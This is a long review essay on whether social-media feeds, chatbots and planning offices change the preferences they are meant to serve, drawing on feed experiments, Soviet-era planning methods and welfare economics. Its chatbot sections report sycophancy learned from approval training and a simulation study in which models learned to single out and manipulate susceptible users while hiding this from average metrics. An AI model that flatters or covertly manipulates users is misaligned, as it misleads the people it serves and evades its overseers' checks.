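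One objection is that the sessions were short, averaging 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues reply that the comparable experiments they found in the same journal had a median exposure of 101 seconds, and many of those still changed opinions. Their own study offers stronger evidence. Among moderates, whether the first video was liberal or conservative had an effect two or three times as large as the smallest algorithm effect the experiments could reliably detect. So 23 minutes was long enough for videos to influence people, but the slant of the later recommendations added little.

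These experiments don't settle whether attitudes change over the long run. If each session moved attitudes by 0.01, the experiments would probably not detect it. Over thirty sessions, those changes would add up to 0.3 if they lasted and accumulated, but to almost nothing if each wore off overnight. Liu and colleagues cite a longer experiment on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched without a detectable effect on their attitudes.

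### Why some experiments find effects and others don't

The results conflict less than the headlines about them. Meta's experiment on like-minded sources on Facebook could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Switching on X's algorithm changed views on policy and news by 0.12 standard deviations, so a slightly smaller effect could have gone unnoticed on Facebook. Neither study found an effect on affective polarization, the outcome on which they overlap most.

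Affective polarization did change when Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostility directly. An outside researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thinks this explains much of the mixed evidence. In the researcher's view, changing the political mix of a feed often has little effect because people react more to animosity than to disagreement. This explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on one experiment with a week of treatment during a heated campaign.

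A more basic difficulty is that these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people and leave the rest of the platform as it was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an algorithm has made everybody seven degrees colder towards the other party, two through the ranking of each person's own feed and five because politicians and friends have learned that angry posts get attention. An experiment would measure only the two degrees, because both the treated and control groups still read the angry posts. Experiments could also overestimate the effect of a platform-wide change. If a platform demoted hostile posts for everyone, people who profit from hostility might learn to phrase it so that the software misses it.

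Experiments that take people off a platform entirely remove more of this influence, though the participants' friends stay on it. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

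Finally, political attitudes may be a poor guide to tastes. Many people have held their party loyalties for decades and share them with friends and family. Few are as attached to their taste for cookery videos, so a null result on partisanship doesn't show that a feed leaves such tastes unchanged. The evidence on tastes is mostly about behaviour. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which Spotify gave some users personalised podcast recommendations. These users streamed more podcasts, but the variety of what each streamed fell by about 11%. This large, well-controlled effect on listening could come entirely from what the app put on the screen, as it did for the random choosers in the video experiment.

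### What users say they want from a feed

A feed can also serve people badly without changing them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 Twitter users about individual tweets, some picked for them by the platform's engagement-based algorithm and some from their chronological feeds. Among political tweets, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. The users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its political tweets, which also made them feel worse about their political opponents.

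Unlike most of the others, this study measured what people want without relying on their clicks. When the researchers reranked tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed contained less anger and hostility. It also contained less from the other side of politics, so giving people what they asked for might isolate them more from opposing views.

The gap between clicks and stated wants resembles the self-control problem in the smartphone experiment, and it gives platforms a reason to ask users what they want. But it doesn't show that preferences changed. These users had been on Twitter for some time, so the feed may already have influenced their answers about it.

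### Chatbots that change people's views

A chatbot can tailor its arguments to one person and reply to her objections, which a feed cannot do. It can also influence people who have not asked for advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. These participants argued for that side more often in their posts, and their answers to a later survey leaned the same way. The survey measured opinions separately from the assisted writing, and a comparison group wrote without help, but the researchers did not check whether the new opinions lasted.

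In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it briefly with a chatbot that argued against it with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, compared with people who had talked to the chatbot about something else, and the reduction was still there two months later. The study meets the requirements of a comparison group and a follow-up better than any of the feed experiments. But it changed a belief about facts rather than a preference, and many people would count the change as an improvement, much as they would approve of Diana's exercise.

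In both studies, researchers chose the direction in which the chatbot pushed. A commercial chatbot might acquire a direction from its training.

### Training on approval

Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. A known side effect is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five leading AI assistants. The paper also found that, in the judgements used for training, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and the software that imitates their judgements sometimes rated a well-written flattering answer above a correct one.

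In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and impulses. According to the company's explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A small trial before the release had missed the problem, suggesting only that users liked the new version, but some expert testers who looked at its answers had felt that something was slightly off.

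Training on approval can have worse results in simulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. This would be hard to see in an average over all users. The study is evidence about what training can produce, but it includes no measurements of people.

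*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports the most relevant experiments, with 1,604 participants. Some discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The same answers that changed people earned higher approval, so training on approval would reinforce the change. The study measured intentions straight after the conversation, so it does not show whether anyone actually failed to apologise or still felt in the right a month later.

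### Evidence from everyday chatbot use

Records of ordinary use cover far more people than experiments do, but they have no comparison group. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for signs that a conversation might distort the user's beliefs, replace her own value judgements or lead her to act against her values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, which is still a lot of conversations when use is so heavy. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for these effects. The researchers saw only the conversations, so they could not tell whether the chatbot had changed how people make decisions, since a person who asks a chatbot to decide for her may have been just as willing to ask a friend.

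In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tried to detect the whole feedback loop between language models and their users. They suggest that models learn people's beliefs from text, repeat them to users with added confidence, and then learn from text those users have influenced. Over time this could entrench existing beliefs, including false ones, and make people's ideas less diverse. They illustrated the mechanism with simulations, then looked for it in a large public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The diversity of ideas in users' messages fell suddenly after the release of some new model versions and stayed lower.

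The loop would produce such a pattern, but a new version could also narrow the range of topics overnight by attracting different users or leading the same users to bring different tasks. The suddenness of the change counts slightly against the hypothesis, since people's beliefs would have to change soon after each release. The data also cover only the ideas in people's messages, which are indirect evidence of their preferences.

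### Which links of the loop researchers have observed

The early links are well established. Services record what people do and adapt to it, sometimes quickly. Liu and colleagues cite a test with automated accounts in which YouTube's recommendations stopped reflecting a history of extremist viewing soon after the accounts switched to moderate videos. Changing the recommendations also changes what people watch, hear and follow.

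The link between exposure and changes in the person is weaker, but it exists. Experiments on X and with chatbots found changes, but mostly in attitudes or beliefs. The feed experiments provide almost no evidence of what remains after the feed returns to normal, and the lasting effects they have found are small.

There is also some evidence that people changed by a system go on to affect that system. On X, the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, whose posts then appeared in their feeds. Users' approval also helped make GPT-4o more flattering. But the X study did not involve retraining a model on data from the changed users, and OpenAI did not report whether the flattery had changed what its users wanted.

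Nobody appears to have followed the same people through the full loop, in which a service changes their preferences, retrains on the resulting data, and then changes them further. The usual experiment can't do this. Participants' personal recommendations may respond to their behaviour, but a few thousand people barely affect an underlying model that learns from hundreds of millions.

A better experiment would give separate communities, such as users in different cities, their own copies of the recommender. The company would retrain each copy only on its own community's data for a year or more, while independent surveyors asked people what they wanted. The company would then give all the communities the same feed, and the surveyors would repeat their questions some months later. Barlacchi and colleagues list limited access to companies' data and short periods of observation among the reasons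 researchers so often use simulations instead. A platform would face neither obstacle, but it would have to run different systems side by side for a long time and publish the results even if they were unwelcome.

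## How planned economies looked for an optimum, and whose preferences they used

A feed's software chooses among existing videos or posts, whereas a central planning office also has to decide what to make, so it needs facts about factories as well as people. Twentieth-century economists devised several ways for an office to collect the facts about factories. Most of these take what people want as given.

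### The planning problem

*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012) lists what a planner needs to treat a whole economy as an optimisation problem. She needs to know the available resources and the techniques that turn them into goods, and she needs an objective function that scores every possible mix of goods.

Suppose a town has 120 hours of labour and 120 hours of machine time a week. A coat takes two hours of labour and one of machine time, while a pair of boots takes one hour of labour and two of machine time. The planner values a coat at 5 points and a pair of boots at 4. Her best plan is 40 coats and 40 pairs of boots, which uses up both resources and scores 360.

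The solution also gives each resource a shadow price, which is how much one more unit would add to the score. With one more hour of labour, the town could make two thirds of a coat more and a third of a pair of boots less, so the shadow price of labour is 2. The shadow price of machine time is 1.

Shadow prices depend on the objective function, so they are not purely technical facts. If the planner valued a coat at 9, her best plan would be 60 coats and no boots. Half the machine time would go unused, so the shadow price of machine time would be zero.

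### Material balances

Soviet planners mostly used material balances, which match the supply of each product to all its uses. Albert and Hahnel quote a simplified version of this method by the economist Benjamin Ward.

1. The planning bureau tells each industry how much of its product the final users should get.
2. Each industry reports the inputs it would need to make that much.
3. The bureau adds up these requests and sends them back as extra orders.
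4. The industries report what the extra orders require, and the exchange continues until the additions are too small to matter.

For example, suppose that a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel, and final users should get 100 tonnes of coal and 40 of steel. The steelworks ask for 20 tonnes of coal and the mines for 10 tonnes of steel. Those extra orders require another 5 tonnes of coal and 2 of steel, and the next round adds 1 and 0.5. The totals settle at about 126 tonnes of coal and 53 of steel. In symbols, the bureau is solving

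x = Ax + d

where d is final demand, A lists the inputs that each product requires and x is total output. Samothrakis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, describes Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, as doing something close to this by hand, over months of back and forth.

The bureau can start without knowing any industry's techniques, but it must already have the list of final demands. The method ignores limits on production and alternative techniques, and it doesn't compare the list with others that might be better. It makes a plan consistent, which is hard to do by hand, but it doesn't search for an optimum.

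### Kantorovich's linear programming

Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet mathematician, helped to invent linear programming, a method for finding an optimum. The coats and boots example is a small linear programme. "Linear" means that the hundredth coat takes the same inputs as the first and adds the same amount to the score.

Here the centre must know all the resources and techniques in advance, sorted into categories fine enough that any item can replace any other in its category. It also needs a weight for every good. Kantorovich avoided the weights by maximising the output of a "given assortment", meaning goods in fixed proportions. If the town's planner wants two coats for every pair of boots, for example, she can get at most 48 coats and 24 pairs of boots. But Shalizi objects that somebody must still choose the proportions, just as somebody would have had to choose the weights.

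### Lange's trial and error

In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that a planning board could imitate a market. The board announces prices, and firms report how much they would buy and produce. The board then raises the price of anything in short supply and lowers the price of anything in surplus, repeating this until supply matches demand. Decades later, Lange called the market "one of the oldest historical devices for solving simultaneous equations" (quoted in Pałka 2020, *Algorithmic Central Planning*) and thought that electronic computers could now do the same work.

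A planning board that follows consumers' preferences only needs to observe shortages and surpluses. It doesn't need to know anyone's utility function, the formula that scores how well a set of goods satisfies a person's or a planner's preferences. If the board wants the economy to serve its own goals, it needs a utility function for those goals.

However, consumers' tastes may change during the search. Each trial price changes what people buy, and if they grow fond of what is cheap, the board is adjusting its prices to demand that its earlier prices helped create. When no price needs further revision, the board has reached something like the stable point of a retrained model, but it might have settled on different prices if it had started from different ones.

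### Malinvaud's procedure

In the 1960s the French economist Edmond Malinvaud worked out how a central planner could find the best plan without knowing what its factories can produce. The planner sends out prices, and each factory replies with the production plan that is worth most at those prices. The planner keeps every reply and assumes that each factory can also carry out any mixture of its known plans. It finds the mixture that scores highest on its own utility function, calculates how much of one good would make up for losing a unit of another at that point, and sends out those rates as the next prices.

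Suppose the centre in the coat town knows only that the town can make 6 coats and 18 pairs of boots. The centre's utility function multiplies the number of coats by the number of pairs of boots, so the starting plan scores 108.

| Round | Price of a coat : price of boots | Factory's reply (coats, boots) | Best known plan (coats, boots) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 : 1 | 60, 0 | 30, 10 | 300 |
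| 2 | 1 : 3 | 0, 60 | 30, 30 | 900 |
| 3 | 1 : 1 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 | 1,600 |

After three rounds, the centre has found the best plan without learning how many hours a coat takes. Malinvaud proved that every interim plan is feasible, that the score never falls and that it approaches the highest possible value. The proof requires, among other things, that any mixture of feasible plans is also feasible. Large fixed costs break this condition, since half an assembly line does not produce half as many cars.

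The centre relies on the utility function, not the exchange, to know whether people want equal numbers of coats and boots. Albert and Hahnel quote Malinvaud as explicitly assuming "a utility function which is known by the central agency". The centre must also know its resources, the range of acceptable consumption and one feasible plan to start from.

Later procedures vary what the centre and the factories send each other. In Martin Weitzman's procedure, for instance, the centre sends targets that are too ambitious and the factories scale them down. These methods also assume honest replies, although a manager who understates what his factory can do may get an easier target. Albert and Hahnel accept that this is a serious problem but point out that shareholders have a similar one with the managers they hire. They conclude that the difficulty of learning about techniques is no longer a theoretical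 obstacle to planning. They then discuss three possible sources from which the centre could learn the function that Malinvaud gave it.

### Leaders who decide what people need

Political leaders could choose the objective function themselves. Albert and Hahnel imagine a Stalin or a Mao who knows which activities fulfil people, which develop their capacities and which produce "socialist citizens", though they don't suggest that anyone ever had such knowledge. Shalizi adds that one person can't have real preferences about every ball bearing and shoe size, so a dictator has to leave most choices to officials who don't know what he would want either.

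This source is the most openly exposed to the loop, because a leader who wants the economy to produce a new kind of citizen intends to change people's preferences. If he succeeds, citizens will approve of the plan, and he can cite their approval as evidence that he knew what they needed.

In *Dictatorship over Needs* (1983), the Hungarian philosophers Ferenc Fehér, Agnes Heller and György Márkus argued that the apparatus that controlled production in Soviet-type societies also determined which needs people could satisfy, and they made this control central to their account of those societies. Their claim could mean that the state controlled what people got or that it controlled what they wanted. The historical evidence is much stronger for the first.

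According to Pałka, Soviet-type plans fixed output sector by sector, usually for five years, and citizens often needed an official coupon as well as money to buy things. Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, cites evidence that Soviet officials regarded planning from final demand as "bourgeois" and never allowed it, so they planned industrial goods such as steel instead. Soviet institutes also drew up norms of "rational" consumption, which stated how much of various foods and clothes a person should have. Such a norm substitutes an expert's view of welfare for the person's own preferences.

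Late Soviet planners tried to predict demand, according to a story that Samothrakis takes from the filmmaker Adam Curtis. A woman who had worked at Gosplan told an interviewer that its computers had predicted a demand for stacked heels. By the time the factories had their instructions, stacked heels were out of fashion. The story has passed through several people, but if it is true, it counts against the idea that the state controlled what people wanted, because shoppers' tastes changed independently of the planners and faster than the planners could follow.

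### Prices in the shops

The planner could instead let people spend money in shops and set prices so that nothing runs out or piles up. It would then use those prices as the weights in its objective function. If a coat sold for twice as much as a pair of boots, the planner would count it as worth twice as much. Albert and Hahnel say that, by the standards of traditional welfare economics, a planned economy run this way could do as well as a perfectly competitive market. It would reach a Pareto optimum, a state in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

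That result holds however unequally money is distributed, so a rich person's whim can count for more than something a poor person needs. Equal incomes would remove this problem, but parks and clean air would still have no shop price.

Shop prices also reflect tastes that earlier plans helped to form. Suppose two towns have the same resources and techniques as before, and their people start with the same tastes. One town's early plans fill the shops with coats, and the other's fill them with boots. Each town spends 360 on clothing in total, and its people come to spend 80% of that on whichever item their shops had plenty of.

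| | Coat town | Boot town |
|---|---|---|
| Current plan (coats, boots) | 48, 24 | 24, 48 |
| Spending (coats, boots) | 288, 72 | 72, 288 |
| Shop prices (coat, boots) | 6, 3 | 3, 6 |
| Score of its own plan at its own prices | 360 | 360 |
| Score of the other town's plan at its own prices | 288 | 288 |

Each town's plan scores as high as its resources allow when valued at the town's own shop prices, and copying the other town's plan would lower that score. Both sets of prices are accurate, but a planner who used them would never discover that the difference between the towns began with an earlier planner's choice.

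Bowles's work on markets and tastes suggests that a market economy could also end up in either position. But a planner who uses shop prices to claim she has found the optimum has a particular problem, because her own office decided what the shops sold.

### Votes

Citizens could also vote on the weights. In Albert and Hahnel's version, each citizen distributes 1,000 points among goods and kinds of work, and the centre uses each item's total as its weight. Unlike shop prices, votes can cover public goods and don't depend on income.

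Nobody could sensibly fill in a ballot covering millions of products. Shalizi considers letting people vote on summaries of rival plans instead, for example more housing against more transport. The planning office would then have to fill in the details, and many of those decisions, such as which kinds of housing to build, also involve values.

Albert and Hahnel argue that equal votes are unfair when some people have more at stake, even if every voter is perfectly informed. If 200 people work in the coat factory of a town with 100,000 voters, they have only 0.2% of the votes on which machines they will use all day. Albert and Hahnel would give these workers a larger share because the choice affects them more.

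A vote held after a plan has taken effect can reflect preferences that the plan shaped, just as the canteen's diners would vote to keep whichever dish they had been eating. Repeated voting lets people correct a plan they dislike, but it also lets the first plan influence every later vote. Work may shape preferences too, since people who have followed orders for years may stop asking for a say and give fewer points to jobs that offer one. Albert and Hahnel offer a formal proof of this process.

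### Hayek's easy case

The socialist calculation debate, about whether planning can work, began with the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises. He argued that if the state owned all the factories, machines and materials would have no market prices, so planners could not rationally compare ways of producing things. Lange's trial-and-error prices were a reply to this.

Friedrich Hayek then shifted the argument from calculation to knowledge. In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which Pałka quotes at length, he argued that nobody ever has all the data needed to solve society's economic problem. Knowledge of what people want and what they can make is scattered among them, often incomplete and always changing. Hayek accepted that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic if we had all the relevant information, started from "a given system of preferences" and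 knew all the available means.

The loop causes trouble even in Hayek's easy case. Suppose a planner receives everybody's complete and accurate rankings on 1 January, uses logic to work out the best plan for them, and carries it out. By December people rank things differently, partly because of the plan, and a different plan is best for the new rankings. The planner has full information about both sets of preferences, but she still needs a reason to count one rather than the other, or a way to combine them. Hayek's easy case avoids this problem by starting from a single given system of preferences.

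### Scale and objectives

In the notebook *Planned Economies* (2021), Shalizi argues that the obstacles to planning come down to scale and objectives. He is a market socialist who thinks that unequal markets give far too much weight to the rich, so his argument isn't a defence of capitalism.

Shalizi's argument about scale starts from the best general guarantee on how long it takes to solve a linear programme. The number of arithmetic steps grows roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5, so a problem with a thousand times as many variables takes about 30 billion times as long. The Soviet Union had around 12 million distinct products in 1983, and Shalizi generously assumes that a computer could plan for 12 million variables in one second. But a coat in Moscow is no use to somebody in Smolensk, so the planner needs a separate variable for each product in each place. With only 1,000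 places, the calculation would take about 1,000 years.

Accepting a slightly worse plan saves very little time, and calculating only the best prices is just as hard by any known method. Splitting the economy into parts that each plan for themselves would help a lot, but Shalizi points out that the parts would then look much like firms. The 1,000-year figure dates from 2012 and is based on a guarantee that covers every possible linear programme. Faster computers and special structure in real economies could reduce it a lot, so this is the weaker of his two objections.

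Better computers don make it any easier to choose what a planned economy should maximise. A firm has a ready-made objective in profit. An economy as a whole can't use profit, because money is a claim on what other people produce and it makes no sense for an economy to maximise its claims on itself. Citizens disagree about what should replace profit, and Shalizi knows of no voting method that settles such disagreements satisfactorily.

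He also expects people to be unhappy even with a plan they all agreed on, because they can only guess what they will want. He concludes that planners need continual feedback, such as records of what sells and what stays on the shelf. Such feedback helps planners correct bad guesses. But people may also come to like a plan they would have rejected, and then the planner can't tell from the feedback that their preferences have changed.

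### The case that data and computing have answered Hayek

Pałka argues that Hayek's objection depended on the technology of his time. He takes the old objections in turn.

- Nobody could collect the knowledge. Pałka answers that phones, ratings and connected machines already collect much of it.
- Nobody had a method of allocating resources. Machine learning can find patterns in huge sets of data, and the planner can take efficiency as the goal.
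- Nobody could do the calculations. Many computers can now share them.
- Nobody could put the plan into practice. Tracking systems, delivery apps and eventually driverless vehicles would help.

He doesn't claim to have proved that planning would beat markets. His answer about collecting data is the strongest for existing products, but he goes too far in saying that Google, Facebook and Amazon know people's preferences better than the people do. The studies of smartphone users and Twitter feeds found that people's use can differ from what they say they want. In his answer about calculation, he gives no estimate to compare with Shalizi's.

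Pałka allows preferences to change. In the planned life he imagines, an algorithm chooses your breakfast, your work and your date, and adjusts its choices according to your ratings. If you complain about too much salmon, you get beef the next day. You may still choose for yourself, but your choices turn out worse than the planner's, and you gradually stop making them.

In a footnote, though, Pałka qualifies his comparison with markets, saying that planning and markets would in theory produce exactly the same outcome if information were perfect and people's preferences did not depend on how they convey information. A service that learns from ratings and then decides what people experience next would probably break the second condition. Pałka recognises this danger. He connects authoritarianism with how much room people have to shape their own preferences, and observes that people could easily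 feel happy if the planner were also "in charge of the needs-creation".

So a planner can use data and computing to measure people's current wants every day and in great detail, but not to decide whether she should defer to wants that her own plans have produced. With perfect data on the coat town and the boot town, she would only confirm that each town has its best plan.

### Planning for demand that people report or that software forecasts

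Samothrakis's 2020 proposal is a more modest and more concrete plan that would supply basic goods alongside the market, with software recalculating it every night. Factories would report what they need for different levels of output. Citizens would report what they want, or the software would infer it from buying habits, questions or votes. The software would then sort citizens into consumption profiles, and each plan would be judged by its worst shortfall for any profile.

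The proposal relies on forecasting preferences. Samothrakis argues that people broadly agree on needs such as food, shelter and electricity, and that software can predict demand if consumption changes slowly. He leaves scarce goods to the market because preferences for them are too personal to calculate. Restricting the plan to basic needs makes the forecasts more plausible. It also limits how much the plan can change the preferences it is meant to satisfy, since a plan is unlikely to alter people's need for heat.

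Below that level, the plan can again shape the preferences it uses. People need food, but what the plan delivers can influence whether they want rice or potatoes. Samothrakis would also keep the profiles in line with what the economy can produce. That is practical, but it means the planner partly learns what people have come to expect.

His simulations solved the basic equations for up to 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods in under 20 seconds on a desktop computer. This result doesn't refute Shalizi, because solving x = Ax + d for a known demand is much easier than searching for the best plan, and 50,000 goods is far fewer than 12 million.

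By 2024 Samothrakis had become more critical of such methods. In his later paper he writes that advertising, trends and word of mouth create demand as much as planners discover it. He admits that his own basic model instead assumes that what made people happy yesterday will make them happy tomorrow. He also warns that planning from 2023 input tables would at best produce a perfect 2023 economy in 2030.

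His remedy is to plan for preferences that nobody knows yet. He borrows a measure from reinforcement learning that rates a situation by how well an agent could do from it, averaged over many possible reward functions. By this standard, flour is better than a ready meal because people can make many things from it. The planner would therefore concentrate on tools, materials and instructions, and people would make more of their final goods themselves.

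This is the only one of these proposals designed for preferences that change, and it gives the planner less reason to steer people towards any particular want. But somebody still has to decide which possible preferences to average over and how much weight to give each. The plan also favours people who enjoy making things over those who would rather buy them ready-made, and after some years it may lead more people to enjoy making things.

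### A computer test of planners against markets

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with two simulated markets in the same artificial economies, each with 150 sectors and 140 firms. It scores the results by a weighted sum of eleven kinds of loss, including shortages, inequality, pollution and violations of rights. In the first ten economies, the planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary market and 0.27 for one with extra hedging against shortages. The planner also had the lowest loss in every other economy tested, under every set of weights.

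He rightly warns against reading this as a victory for planning. In a typical economy, 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm and no new firm could enter them, while the planner covered every sector. Only the planner used the information about which inputs each product requires. It also had a rule for supplying essential goods, which the scoring rewarded, and the program set the planner's rights violations to zero.

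Preferences are fixed in this test. The program draws the true demand for each good at random before production begins, and it scores all three systems against the same figures. The planner's estimates of these figures have an average error of about 3%. A setting called "preference drift" makes market demand noisier and leads the planner to hold larger reserves, but it doesn't change the true demand used for scoring.

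Fernández Salguero suggests many improvements, such as letting new firms enter and holding every system to the same production constraints. Testing the loop would also require letting demand respond to what each system delivers. After a few simulated years, the planner and the two markets would each face a different population, and the scoring program would need a rule for whose demand to use.

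## What changing preferences do to the economic case for any optimum

Economists can judge a plan or a market without first agreeing on an objective function for the whole society. They ask whether it is a Pareto optimum, in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. If Ann has tea but wants coffee, and Ben has coffee but wants tea, both would gain from a swap, so they reach a Pareto optimum only after swapping.

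Pareto optimality is a weak test. An economy in which one man owns almost everything can pass it, because helping the others would make him worse off. But economists have built three famous theorems about competitive markets on it, which Albert and Hahnel summarise before changing the assumptions. Under suitable conditions, there are prices at which supply equals demand in every market, and trading at those prices leads to a Pareto optimum. A government can also reach any Pareto optimum it wants by first redistributing what people own and then letting them trade.

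### Why economists hold tastes fixed

The theorems assume that each person has a single ranking that never changes. Suppose instead that Ann and Ben never swap, and that after a month Ann has come to prefer tea and Ben coffee. They are now at a Pareto optimum, although each has the same drink as before. Rubinstein and Wolinsky (2019) point out in *Biased Preferences Equilibrium* that if preferences could adjust without limit, any feasible arrangement could trivially count as an equilibrium. The Pareto test, applied to the adjusted preferences, would then rule nothing out.

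Friedman's division of labour between economists and psychologists is one reason for ignoring this possibility. Another is the moral principle, named after the economist Lionel Robbins, that economists should take people's tastes as given and not judge them. Albert and Hahnel reject the principle as a complete basis for welfare economics, but they understand its appeal. People want the right to choose what kind of people they become, and an economist who judges their tastes may end up working for a government that does the same.

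Fixed tastes also make it easy to interpret a match between what people want and what the economy provides. With tastes fixed, the match must come from supply adjusting to what people want, which is some evidence that the economy serves them well.

### Galbraith, Hayek and wants that production creates

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that this picture no longer fitted rich countries. He claimed that many unmet wants there would not exist if people were left to themselves, because producing goods also creates the wants that those goods satisfy. He called this the dependence effect. He concluded that such wants could not be very urgent, and that society should expand public services instead of producing ever more private goods.

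In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), Hayek agrees with Galbraith that people learn most of their wants from a society that already provides what they come to want, but argues that these wants may still be important. He thought that people are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex. Nobody wanted to read Jane Austen before she wrote her novels, and schools deliberately give children a taste for literature. By Galbraith's reasoning, novels would be worth little because nobody would have felt a need for them if they didn't exist.

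Hayek is right that the origin of a want does not determine its value. Forty of the contented diners in the A canteen acquired their liking for A there, and they may enjoy it as much as anyone. But his reply doesn't show that satisfying a created want always leaves people better off. Suppose a woman rates her life at 8 out of 10 until an advertisement makes her ashamed of her kitchen, which lowers the rating to 6. A new kitchen brings it back to 8. The purchase raised her rating by two points, but she is no better off than before she saw the advertisement, and she has spent a lot of money.

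Hayek also objected that Galbraith's wording was ambiguous. "Production creates the wants" could mean that all the goods on display together influence what people want, which Hayek thought obviously true. It could also mean that a particular firm can decide what its customers will want, which he denied, because the firm's rivals also try to influence them and customers learn from one another. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if producers could deliberately determine wants.

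This defence works better for competitive markets than for a planning office or a dominant platform, so Hayek could have used his own concession against the planners. A sole supplier has no rivals to offset its influence, and in the theory of performative power, monopolists can steer people most.

### Four economists on welfare when tastes change

Galbraith and Hayek argued about whether created wants matter. In the 1970s a few economists took up the more technical question of how to judge welfare when tastes change, and Albert and Hahnel review their answers.

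In 1971 C. C. von Weizsäcker modelled a consumer whose tastes depend on what she consumed in the previous period. He proposed ranking one pattern of consumption above another if she could move to it in steps, feeling better off at each one. Robert Pollak objected with the example of a smoker. A non-smoker might refuse three packs a day but prefer half a pack to none. Once used to half a pack, he might still refuse three packs but prefer one pack to half. By such steps he becomes a heavy smoker, and by von Weizsäcker's rule he is better off. Pollak thought the steps showed only that the man didn't understand how habits form. He also showed that, with more than two goods, the ranking von Weizsäcker wanted exists only in special cases.

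A feed could lead someone along the same kind of path while she gives it a good rating at every step. Each rating would be accurate, but she might still have refused the end result if it had been offered to her at the start.

Pollak's conclusion was largely negative. A shopper's purchases reveal what she wants given her present habits. To judge her welfare, an economist also needs to know how she would rank whole situations, habits included, such as whether she would rather be a light smoker with half a pack a day or a non-smoker with none. Her purchases don't reveal that ranking. Pollak saw that this weakens the theorem that competitive markets give people what they want, within the limits of resources. If tastes are malleable enough, the theorem may mean little more than that "people come to want what they get".

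According to Albert and Hahnel, Peter Hammond and Pollak both held that changing tastes leave the fundamental conclusions of welfare economics intact, unless they make it impossible to draw any conclusions about welfare. Von Weizsäcker was more willing to question current preferences. He thought that society should not treat them as final if they come from short-sightedness or a failure to imagine a different world, though he denied that any superior group should dictate values.

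Herbert Gintis went furthest. He pointed out that people have preferences about their own preferences. Someone may wish she cared more for poetry, because it is cheap and the people who love it seem to get a lot from it. More importantly, he questioned whether a Pareto optimum means anything morally when the economy has formed the preferences that define it. He argued that justifying economic institutions by the preferences of people raised to take part in them makes "an arbitrary cut in a system of causal linkages". A close fit between what people want and what the economy supplies might show only that the system is stable.

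Gintis also believed that a market in which tastes change could follow several self-fulfilling paths. If everyone expects opera tickets to be cheap, people learn to like opera, theatres build more seats, and tickets become cheap. If everyone expects them to be expensive, few people learn to like opera, few theatres build seats, and tickets are expensive. He concluded that some kind of planning board would have to choose the path.

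### Activities that satisfy preferences and also form them

Albert and Hahnel agreed with much of this but thought that Gintis had attacked in the wrong place. He stressed how little people know about their future tastes. In their 1990 book, they grant people perfect knowledge and look for what still goes wrong. Their model, which Albert and Hahnel set out for a single person, has three parts:

satisfaction in period t = U(C(t), activities in period t)

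C(t) = a function of all earlier activities

lifetime well-being = U(0) + U(1) + … + U(T)

C(t) stands for the person's characteristics, meaning her personality, skills, knowledge and values. These determine how much she enjoys each thing she does, and what she does now changes them for later. Every activity therefore has a fulfilment effect on her present preferences and a development effect on her future ones. (The general version can also give less weight to later periods.)

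Suppose, with invented numbers, that a piano lesson gives a girl 2 points of enjoyment today and adds 1 point to each of five concerts she will attend as an adult. Its total value is 7. A night of gambling gives a man 3 points but takes 1 point off each of ten quiet evenings afterwards, so its total value is −7. An economist who ignores these development effects records 2 and 3, and wrongly ranks the gambling above the lesson. This is the point of Theorem 6.1, which Albert and Hahnel doubt many economists would dispute. Economists already count the effect of training on a worker's later income, and under the theorem they would also count the effect of experience on later enjoyment.

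### When a match between supply and demand means less

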